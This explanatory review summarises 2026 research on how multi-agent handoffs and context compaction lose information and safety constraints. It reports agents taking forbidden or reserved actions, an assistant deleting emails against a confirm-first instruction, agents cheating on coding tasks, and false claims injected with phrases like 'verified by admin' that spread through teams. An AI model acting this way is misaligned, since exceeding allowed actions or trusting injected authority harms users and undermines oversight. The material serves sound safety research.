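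Scores after a few edits are a poor guide to scores after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty. Compounding the early loss doesn't predict the final score either. Gemini finished at 81, but would have finished at about 72 if it had kept losing 3.2% per pair of edits. One possible reason is that most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so later rounds repeated earlier ones and couldn't remove details that were already gone.

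The amount of damage depended heavily on the kind of document. Of the 19 models, 17 left Python code essentially undamaged, but even Gemini, the best model overall, kept a score of at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. The four GPT models tested with basic tools for handling files and running code scored about six points lower on average than they did without them, although better-designed tools might change that.

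These losses are far larger than those of Zeng's strong relay, probably mostly because the task was to transform text rather than copy it. But the documents were also much longer. Zeng's messages were between 135 and 200 tokens in the formats with reported lengths, while these documents had thousands of tokens and were surrounded by 8,000 to 12,000 more of related material that the edits didn't need.

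### Handing on what nobody has worked out yet

In all of these experiments, the information existed in full at the start. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026) studied agents that had to discover information before they could pass it on.

Liu built 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one other move. The player has to learn all this by trial and error. Each attempt, called a "life", is scored from 0 to 5 for how far the player gets. The next life has the same rules but a different layout and starting values, so a list of winning moves from one life won't work in the next.

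Each world comes with a designer's note that explains its rules in at most 300 characters. With the note, deepseek-v4.1-flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. A writer who knows the rules can therefore explain them in 300 characters well enough for a player to use them.

Liu then compared two ways of learning over eight lives. In one, a single agent plays all eight and keeps its whole history. In the other, a relay of eight agents plays one life each, and each agent receives only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before. Let $S$ be the average score of an agent that starts with no information, $R$ the relay's score and $M$ the single agent's, with $R$ and $M$ averaged over the last four lives. The share of learning that doesn't get through is

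$$\frac{M - R}{M - S}$$

For gpt-6.1-sol, the scores were $S = 1.96$, $R = 3.77$ and $M = 4.41$, so 26% of the learning was lost. Across six models, the share lost ranged from 19% to 48%. By its eighth life, a relay had typically got as far as a single agent did in about four lives.

The loss depended on how hard a world was to learn. The relay lost almost nothing (0.03 points) on worlds where gpt-6.1-sol playing alone reached the goal within two lives, but 1.01 points on worlds where the solo player needed five or more lives or never succeeded. If one life is enough to understand a rule, the note only has to state that rule. Stronger models still lost points, but on harder worlds.

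### Writing from the record

A relay differs from a single agent in three ways: the player changes, the record of the past is cut to 300 characters, and each note after the first is based on an earlier note. Liu separated the effects of these differences with two more versions of the experiment. The scores below are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where its relay lost most.

| Version | What each new player reads | What the writer of a note can read | Score |
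|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary relay ($R$) | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| Relay with a record for the writer ($C$) | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Relay of full records ($F$) | The record of every earlier life | No notes | 4.29 |
| Single agent ($M$) | Its own whole history | No notes | 4.24 |

The total loss splits into

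$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

which here is $2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$. Changing the player cost nothing measurable. Compressing the full record once cost 0.82 points. Writing each note without access to the earlier lives cost another 1.82, or 70% of the loss. For gpt-6-astra, the strongest model tested, access to the record regained 82%. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra it regained only 40%, and a single compression cost that model slightly more than repeated compression did.

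The figures of 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the ten worlds with the largest measured loss. Some of those worlds were included because the relay had bad luck, and they would have scored better in new runs even without any change. Liu also ran gpt-6.1-sol on all 56 worlds, which avoids this problem, and giving the writer the record regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

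Better instructions did not make up for not having the record. On the ten hardest-hit worlds, asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. Allowing ordinary notes to run to 1,500 characters helped more, raising the score to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

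Liu's explanation is that a note records its writer's conclusions and leaves out observations the writer couldn't yet interpret. For example, a lamp blinking twice in one life may mean nothing until someone compares it with a life in which the lamp stayed dark. By then the first player has left the blinking out of its note, so no later player can make the comparison. The notes support this explanation, because when a rule was missing from one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes, the next note included it only 14% of the time.

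The notes didn't always preserve known rules either. When one note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time. At that rate, only about 56% of rules would survive five handoffs if nobody rediscovered the lost ones. Zeng's strong relay did far better, but its agents were told to keep everything and had no 300-character limit.

People may be better at passing on messages. Liu modelled the experiment on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people passed on messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each person in those chains had two lives, and the next player could reuse the same route, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work such as software engineering, where nobody has a complete list of the rules to check a note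 against.

### Running summaries in working systems

A single agent on a long job faces the same problem when its context fills up. The software around the model replaces older history with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a common method as

$$S_t = C(S_{t-1}, \Delta_t)$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $\Delta_t$ is what has happened since, and $C$ is the model that writes the new summary. This is Liu's ordinary relay with one agent in every position.

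*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact through such a process with gpt-6-luna: a user's loyalty to a particular skincare brand. In session 8, the fact appeared 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary was 1,255 words long and the fact appeared 93% of the way through. Over the next five sessions, each rewrite exceeded the word limit, so software cut off the end, and the brand was lost because of its position in the summary.

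Summaries can also affect whether an agent finishes its work. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* tested the last decision before an agent ended its task, changing only the history the agent could see. The agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with a short summary, and 77.2% when software kept the most recent part of the history word for word, at the same length as the summary. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of missing information from that of a misleading account of progress.

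Summarising can still help. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent filling in expense reports completed 71.0% of them with its full history, 79.0% with only its last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls plus a summary of earlier steps. The full history contained many old snapshots of the forms, and the agent sometimes acted on them. The summary dropped the snapshots and kept a list of what the agent had already done.

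Liu's remedy depends on the original record still existing somewhere. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reports that, after compaction, Claude Code gives the agent the location of the full transcript and a warning that the summary may be out of date. The agent can then look up a detail when it knows it needs it. This is less thorough than rereading everything, because an agent won't search for an observation it doesn't know exists.

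Instructions are simpler to protect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, recommends copying the standing rules from their source into the context after every summary, so that repeated paraphrasing can't weaken a rule such as a prohibition. It also describes keeping the user's words verbatim up to a size limit, although one very long pasted text can use up the whole limit.

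Rewriting each summary from the full record requires rereading the record as well as storing it. If a job has $n$ stages of equal length, the writer of a running summary reads each stage once. A writer who starts again from the record every time reads $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ stages, which is 36 for a job with eight stages and 1,275 for one with fifty. Liu's games were short enough for all the records to fit in the writer's context. On a long job they may not fit, which is usually why the agent needed a summary.

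## Why do safety requirements weaken in handoffs?

An agent can receive every fact about a safety requirement and still treat it as optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a company wants to send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires security approval before the summary leaves the company, and nobody has given it. A reviewing agent recommends requesting approval. The agent writing the handoff then describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after" and tells the next agent, the executor, to send the summary. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

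Nobody gave approval between the review and the request to send the summary. The executor knew that, so the handoff would have passed a recall test that asked only whether approval had been granted. But the executor treated the missing approval as paperwork to finish later, whereas the reviewer had taken it to mean that the summary couldn't be sent.

Sun and colleagues call these two properties semantic availability (the information is still in the message) and operational preservation (it still restricts what the next agent may do). The handoff kept the information available but removed the restriction.

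### The four parts of a blocker

A blocker is an unresolved condition that forbids an action until it is met. Sun and colleagues write it as

$$z = (s, q, o, f)$$

where $s$ is the stop status, $q$ the unmet prerequisite, $o$ the authority responsible for resolving it, and $f$ a fallback that is allowed in the meantime.

| Part | What the reviewer established | What the handoff contained |
|---|---|---|
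| Stop status | The summary must not go out yet | Approval "should not block the deadline" |
| Prerequisite | Security approval | Security approval, to be completed afterwards |
| Authority | Someone who can grant that approval | Nobody in particular |
| Fallback | Request approval | An instruction to send the summary |

The instruction "Don't send this until the security team approves it, and ask them now" has all four parts and is shorter than the version that caused the trouble, so length isn't the problem here.

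Sun and colleagues count a blocker as deactivated if the handoff no longer makes the action depend on resolving it and shows some sign of weakening, such as softer wording, a postponed check or a missing part. A deactivated blocker may therefore have disappeared or remain as a caveat.

### Five ways to weaken a blocker

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes and used six configurations of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, another model call wrote a handoff, and an executor who saw the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, chose from a short list of actions. The reviewer was correct in every episode, so any loss happened after detection.

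The researchers induced five kinds of change in the handoff. The table gives one version of each.

| Transformation | What happens in the handoff | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral | It leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | It repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Multihop compression | It shortens the record over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
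| Plan assimilation | It puts an existing plan ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | It cites a similar case or an earlier exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

When the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, both rates were zero.

Multihop compression deactivated more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This can happen because deactivation is a property of the message, while the executor's actions also depend on what else it reads and how it has been told to respond.

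Compression mostly deletes parts of a safety requirement, some more often than others. The stop status was lost in 86.1% of the multihop handoffs, but the fallback in only 54.2%. If a fallback such as "request approval" remains, the executor has a safe action to take even when nothing tells it to stop. Ownership deferral can give the executor a reason to proceed. In one of the paper's examples, an old memory note looked like authorization, and the handoff gave the executor only a vague duty to check it.

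In a separate comparison, an ordinary summary led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes and a more compressed one in 83.3%, so compression can't be assumed to be the safer of the two. The more compressed summary also suggested that everyone had agreed to deliver, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shortening from that of social pressure.

### Repairing the message or checking the action

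Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. One remedy restored the blocker's four parts to the message. The other left the message unchanged but told the executor to check for authorization. They ran each handoff through two executor setups, giving 128 runs per condition.

| Condition | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions | Blockers still deactivated |
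|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 6–7% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Executor told to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |

The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, but this wasn't needed to reach 0%. Forbidden actions also fell to 0% when the researchers restored everything except the fallback and left the old recommendation in place.

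The stop status accounted for most of the reduction in forbidden actions. In a related experiment with freshly written handoffs, adding only a status telling the executor to stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while naming only the missing prerequisite cut it to 73.4%.

The experiment's design partly explains that result. The executor had instructions to trust the handoff, choose a safe fallback if it contained an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. The authorization check suggests that a deployed agent with instructions to verify approvals would probably do less harm with the same messages. The transformations were also deliberate, so 76.7% and 97.2% are not estimates of how often ordinary handoffs deactivate blockers. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning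 on chose one in 58.3% of episodes.

With the authorization check, the executor acted safely even when the records it received were bad. Someone who looked only at the outcome would miss the problem, because they would see the executor asking for approval as it should. The note describing approval as a formality would still be on file, and another agent might later use it without the same check.

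Privacy leaks can be hidden in the same way. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed 4,979 logs of agent teams handling confidential information. Filtering the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but leaks in messages between the agents stayed at 68.8% because the filter didn't cover them.

### Constraint drift in ordinary delegation

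Li and colleagues call the general problem "constraint drift", which they define as a safety constraint losing "operational force" as a team works. A constraint has this force if it is available when an agent acts, tied to the authority the agent acts under, checkable against the action's effects, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. In one of their examples, a rule against deleting files outside a particular folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

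*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior* mainly argues for keeping constraints as explicit records that software checks before critical actions. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of evidence that restrictions weaken without anyone inducing it. Its benchmark has 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval, but the tools for those actions remain available. For example, an agent asked only to draft a referral letter also has the tool to fax it.

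Across five models, agents working alone took a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for teams of equals and 11.7% for hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to the agents with the tools. Hierarchies also finished more of the work. When the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time, so adding layers mostly gave agents more chances to violate a restriction that was already missing.

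Xu and colleagues also show that the effect of a bad handoff can depend on which model receives it. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the restriction in 44.7% of tasks but very rarely took a reserved action. When Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, restrictions went missing about as often, but reserved actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9% of tasks, an increase that tests of Sol alone would have missed. Hierarchies made up entirely of Nano agents took reserved actions in about 9% of tasks on average.

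Lost restrictions don't explain all of these violations. In three-level hierarchies running Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents took reserved actions in 23.0% of tasks, but the model judging the logs found the restriction weakened or missing in only 1.0%. That judge missed about a sixth of the losses that human raters found, too few to explain the gap. Most of these agents apparently received the restriction and violated it anyway. Better handoffs wouldn't prevent that, which is a reason to check proposed actions independently as well.

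Limits on how information may be used seem especially easy to lose. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), agents summarised conversations containing both practical facts and limits such as "for the coordinator only". On a scale from 0 (every limit lost) to 1 (every limit intact), ordinary summaries scored about 0.80. Summaries capped at 25 words scored about 0.57, though they kept nearly all the practical facts. GPT-5-mini disclosed the protected information in 73% of cases when the limit was as vague as "use discretion", but in under 15% when it was explicit.

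A handoff that loses information can also make a team too strict. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents on bank customer checks. Some customers shared a name with a politically exposed person, someone banks must scrutinize more closely, but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the handoff left out those differences, the deciding agent escalated a case it should have cleared. In tasks that required two handoffs, a team with an orchestrator lost 22 of the 26 relevant facts it had found when using Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, and 1 of 18 when using gpt-4.1-mini. The agents handled only 8 of 596 cases fully within policy, so we can infer little from these figures about teams that are otherwise competent.

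### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent that compacts its own history can lose instructions too. In February 2026, an AI alignment director at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had started deleting her emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so.

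In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In the published example, the summary had also recast the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, so an agent given the instruction again could still be working from a summary that contradicted it.

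In their wider tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such instructions. Losses were far smaller in a more realistic study, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In 44 real programming sessions, the next summary kept 81% of what users had asked for.

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. About a third of the requests in the real sessions were descriptions of what to build, and summaries lost only 6.2% of these. Excluding them lowers the share of requests kept from 81% to roughly 74%. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly smaller open models and inserted many of their instructions into long, unrelated histories. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to current programming tools, though it covers only one compaction per session.

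The instructions most at risk in the real sessions were those about how to work, of which summaries lost 35.9%, and those about what to leave alone, of which they lost 36.8%. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but no file records that the user asked it not to touch something. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a prohibition.

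They also tracked whether three anti-cheating rules stayed in the summaries made during long programming tasks. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. But the cheating they observed began before the first summary, so the loss of the rules can't have started it.

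*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that lost rules cause violations. Seven models never broke a rule they could see in full, but did so in 30% of episodes after one compaction. The violation rate after compaction was 0% when the summary still implied the rule and 38% when it didn't. The vendor example is consistent with this result, because a summary that described approval as a formality would no longer imply the rule and so would count as having lost it.

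Chen also had some models act on summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn general norms in training, but a company's spending limit exists only in the context.

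Long-term memory can also make a claim look more authoritative than it was. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which an agent's memory keeps a claim but loses the source information that limited what the claim could authorize. For example, an agent told that a vendor had "probably been approved" might remember only that the vendor was approved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and that labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

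*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends copying the rules back into the context after each compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this returned violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens. It works when someone has already identified the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick the rules out of the user's messages, and it kept over 90% of them.

Locking a list of requirements against changes doesn't protect any rule that the list omits or misstates. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent listed a user's requirements, then software locked the list and checked the final decision against it. Even with no attacker, teams using three small models broke a requirement in 11–17% of runs. Giving the Qwen3-8B team a correct list eliminated its remaining violations.

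## How does one wrong statement spread through a team?

A wrong entry in a list of requirements does most of its damage later, when other agents rely on it. The usual rough estimate of that damage multiplies success rates. If each of eight agents gets its step right 95% of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step is right, the team succeeds with probability

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

so agents that each fail one time in twenty make up a team that fails one time in three.

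*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind. Suppose $n$ agents work on separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and any error that reaches the final output ruins it. The team then fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent does, because

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n$$

If a central agent catches each error with probability $d$, the error rate per subtask falls from $p$ to $p(1-d)$. For eight agents with a 5% error rate, catching three out of four errors raises the team's success rate from 66% to 90%.

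In a chain, later agents can also repair what they receive. Let $x_k$ be the probability that the work is right after step $k$, and suppose an agent that receives wrong work puts it right with probability $c$. Then

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + c\,(1-x_k)$$

With $c=0$, this is the product rule. With $c=0.2$, the team's success rate after eight steps is 82%. With $c=0.5$, it is 91%, and further steps hardly change it. The 66% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no one corrects errors.

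The product rule also assumes that agents fail independently. If all eight agents run on the same model and would fail on the same 5% of tasks, the team succeeds 95% of the time. But shared habits can also make the team less reliable. An agent that reads the same false statement in three messages has three chances to accept it, even if all three came from one source. The product rule can't represent this kind of error cascade, in which one error spreads because agents reuse each other's output.

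### A model of adoption

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim, $m$, cascades through a team, much as epidemiologists model infections. An agent adopts $m$ if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. In the charger team, a writer who tells customers that model B is safe has adopted "B passed its heat test", even if the notice never mentions a test. An agent that repeats the claim only to reject it hasn't adopted it.

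Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the wrong statement $m$ in round $t$. The average over the team is $S(t)$, which Xie and colleagues call coverage. A false consensus occurs when $S(t)$ rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for several rounds.

Transmission comes first. Let $\beta$ be the probability that an agent adopts $m$ after reading one message that relies on it. A neighbour $j$ has adopted $m$ with probability $s_j(t)$, so its message fails to pass $m$ on with probability $1-\beta s_j(t)$. If messages act independently, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

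$$f_i(t) = 1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages $i$ reads.

Agents can also drop the claim, because they check it, correct themselves or simply forget it. Let $\delta$ be the probability that this happens in one round. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)f_i(t)$$

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim before but has now adopted it.

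While hardly anyone holds the claim, this simplifies. The product is then close to a plain sum, $f_i(t)\approx\beta\sum_j s_j(t)$, and $1-s_i(t)$ is close to 1. Collecting the agents' probabilities into a vector $\mathbf{s}$ gives

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl((1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by the same matrix again and again makes a vector grow or shrink at a rate that depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. For $A$, the size of that eigenvalue is the spectral radius, $\rho(A)$. The claim therefore multiplies by about $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, which is growth if

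$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

$\rho(A)$ is $n-1$ in a full mesh of $n$ agents and $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a two-way star. For the same $\beta$ and $\delta$, an error therefore grows more slowly at first in the star.

Take a mesh of four agents in which one starts out with the false claim, with $\beta=0.37$ and $\delta=0.025$. (These are the values Xie and colleagues fitted to a five-agent mesh.)

| Round | Agent that started with the claim | Each of the other three | Coverage |
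|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In round 1, each of the three agents reads one message containing the claim and adopts it with probability 0.37. In round 2, each reads the original source again, plus messages from two colleagues who may have adopted the claim. The chance that all three messages fail to persuade an agent is $0.639\times0.863^2\approx0.476$, so an agent that has not yet adopted the claim does so in this round with probability 0.524.

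Here $\rho(A)=3$, and the predicted growth factor is $0.975+3\times0.37=2.085$, which matches the growth from 0.25 to 0.52. In the second round, coverage grows only 1.45-fold because fewer agents are left to convert. Since $\beta\rho(A)=1.11$ and $\delta$ is a probability that cannot exceed 1, no recovery rate could bring this team below the threshold. Its designer would have to cut links or make the agents harder to convince.

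### Where the threshold fails

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by giving a random codeword to one of five agents and running five rounds. They counted an agent as having adopted the codeword if its output contained the exact codeword. They repeated this 20 times for each topology.

| Topology | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
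| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

The mesh has by far the lowest $\beta$, but the error still reaches nearly every agent because each agent has several neighbours that can convert it. If an agent has four converted neighbours, each with a 37% chance of converting it, it adopts the error 84% of the time.

The fitted curves lie close to the data, but this is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the fit adjusts two parameters to match four points on each curve. A codeword also has no meaning, so agents have no reason to doubt it, and $\beta$ here measures copying more than belief. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of attacks that used meaningful false claims, the mean squared error rose to 0.029, a typical error of about 17 percentage points of coverage.

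The strictly one-way chain is a more serious problem for the growth criterion, because coverage reached 0.92 even though the condition $\beta\rho(A)>\delta$ can never hold there. No agent in this chain reads messages from further down the line, so with the agents in order, all the 1s in $A$ lie on one side of the diagonal. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero, which makes $\rho(A)=0$ and $\beta\rho(A)=0$, however readily the agents believe what they read.

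The full equation still works for a chain. It gives a probability of $\beta$ that the claim reaches the second agent on the first attempt, $\beta^2$ for the third and $\beta^3$ for the fourth, which is 0.78 with the fitted value of $\beta$. This is the product rule again, but now applied to the survival of an error. The spectral radius measures whether a claim can keep reinforcing itself by going round in loops, and a chain has no loops. A claim can therefore reach the end of a chain and ruin the final answer without ever reinforcing itself in this way. The same is true of any workflow in which messages never return to an earlier agent.

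In their diagnostics, Xie and colleagues apply the threshold to one star and one mesh but no chains, and they describe the criterion as a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee". Even in those two cases, the sign of the margin $\beta\rho(A)-\delta$ doesn't show whether a claim will take off. They report the margin with no defence and with two strengths of the message-tracing defence described below. All six margins are positive, so the criterion predicts that the claim will take off every time. Coverage reached 0.80 and 0.76 in the undefended teams but stayed between 0.04 and 0.18 in the defended ones. The margin was much smaller in the defended teams, so its size may still help to compare versions of one team.

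### Which false statements spread

Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in teams built with six popular agent frameworks. Several of the teams included a reviewer. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did.

In two star-shaped teams, a notice given to the central agent reached everyone. When the same notice was given to a worker, average coverage was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the notice could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

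However, the experimenters had put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. When they inserted a plainly stated false claim into an ordinary message instead, it almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematical tasks, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the claim reached the final result in 85–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32–52%.

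So the same false statement can die out or spread through the team, depending on how official it sounds. This makes the loss of qualifiers described in the previous section more dangerous, because a claim sounds more official without its "probably".

The paper also argues that errors become harder to reverse over time, which it calls consensus inertia. As evidence, it reports that a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 round of work affected by the error, and a correction at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. But a later correction always comes after more work, and these averages don't measure how often late corrections succeed.

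### Errors that later agents fix

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten topics, from the Roman Empire to blockchain. Each model read the question and all earlier answers. The researchers planted no false statements in the runs they report. They split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (poorly supported).

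In three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. Jamshidi and colleagues call the ratio of the last score to the first the amplification factor, which here was 0.64. They also matched claims between successive answers to track what happened to each one.

| What the next agent did to a claim | Share of claims tracked |
|---|---|
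| Corrected an error | 35.2% |
| Kept an error | 21.3% |
| Weakened an error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
| Damaged or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

Part of this improvement came from saying less, since deleting a doubtful claim lowers the score without making the answer more accurate. The share of claims that matched the reference facts also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The result is therefore less clearly the opposite of a cascade than the score alone suggests.

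The order of the models is also a problem, because GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always third. GPT-5.3's overall average score exactly matches the average of the first-agent scores, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the score of the last agent in the three-agent chains. A fall in score from the first agent to the last could therefore reflect a difference between the two models, even if no agent corrected another.

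A separate comparison in the paper varied the order in which the models answered. GPT-5.3's score for unsupported claims was about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last, which suggests that reading two earlier answers reduces unsupported claims by around a fifth rather than a third. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions.

Errors mostly fade here but take over entire teams in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that a model asked about photosynthesis can compare another agent's claim with what it learned in training, while a model told that a company has moved its data has nothing to check the claim against. Zeng's relays copied a wrong name about as faithfully as the right one, which is consistent with this explanation.

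The most worrying errors are therefore those about the user's own affairs, such as a supplier's name, a spending limit or the result of last week's test. Benchmarks built on general knowledge hardly measure these errors.

### Predicting spread from each agent's response

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when agents have or lack an uncorrupted source. They used three Qwen models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, to run six kinds of team on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In one condition, they planted an error in the shared task input, so every agent that read that input saw it. In the other, only one agent saw the error.

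When all the agents saw the error, accuracy averaged over the six teams fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A team can therefore usually withstand one agent's mistake, but not a wrong document in a shared folder, because the agents who might have objected have read it too.

The largest model was the most accurate in every team, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the team with a feedback loop.

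Yu and colleagues' main contribution is REPA, a three-stage method for predicting such effects from measurements of each agent. REPA gives every agent its own response to errors, whereas Xie and colleagues use a single $\beta$ in their model and so assume that all agents are equally easy to convince.

1. Run the same question twice, once as normal and once with a planted error. A scoring model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro in the main setup, rates how much each agent's input and output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
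2. From many such pairs, estimate two matrices for each agent. One describes how changes in upstream messages alter its input, and the other how changes in its input alter its output.
3. Multiply these responses along every path from the error to the final answer, and add up the paths.

With one number in place of each matrix, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the researcher in the charger team makes an error, and imagine that the writer's draft changes by 0.9 for each unit of change in the researcher's message. The checker responds with a factor of 0.5 to changes in the draft and 0.3 to changes in the research, which it also reads directly. The effect on the checker's output is

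$$0.3 + 0.9\times0.5 = 0.75$$

In matrix form, the predicted change in the final output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = C\sum_{k=0}^{L}W^kMB\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the measured change at the source, $B$ feeds it into the agents' inputs, and $M$ holds each agent's response. Each multiplication by $W$ carries the change one agent further, and $C$ selects the final answer. $L$ is the length of the longest path. If agents take several turns, each turn is a separate step, so a feedback loop becomes a finite path.

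This works for the chain, even though $W$ also has a spectral radius of zero there. The prediction adds up what gets through before the workflow ends, which determines the answer, and doesn't depend on long-run growth.

Yu and colleagues' method ranked the experimental conditions by how much an error would change the final output. On questions it hadn't seen, the rank correlation with the measured order averaged 0.84 over the three models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change straight from the source without using the team's structure.

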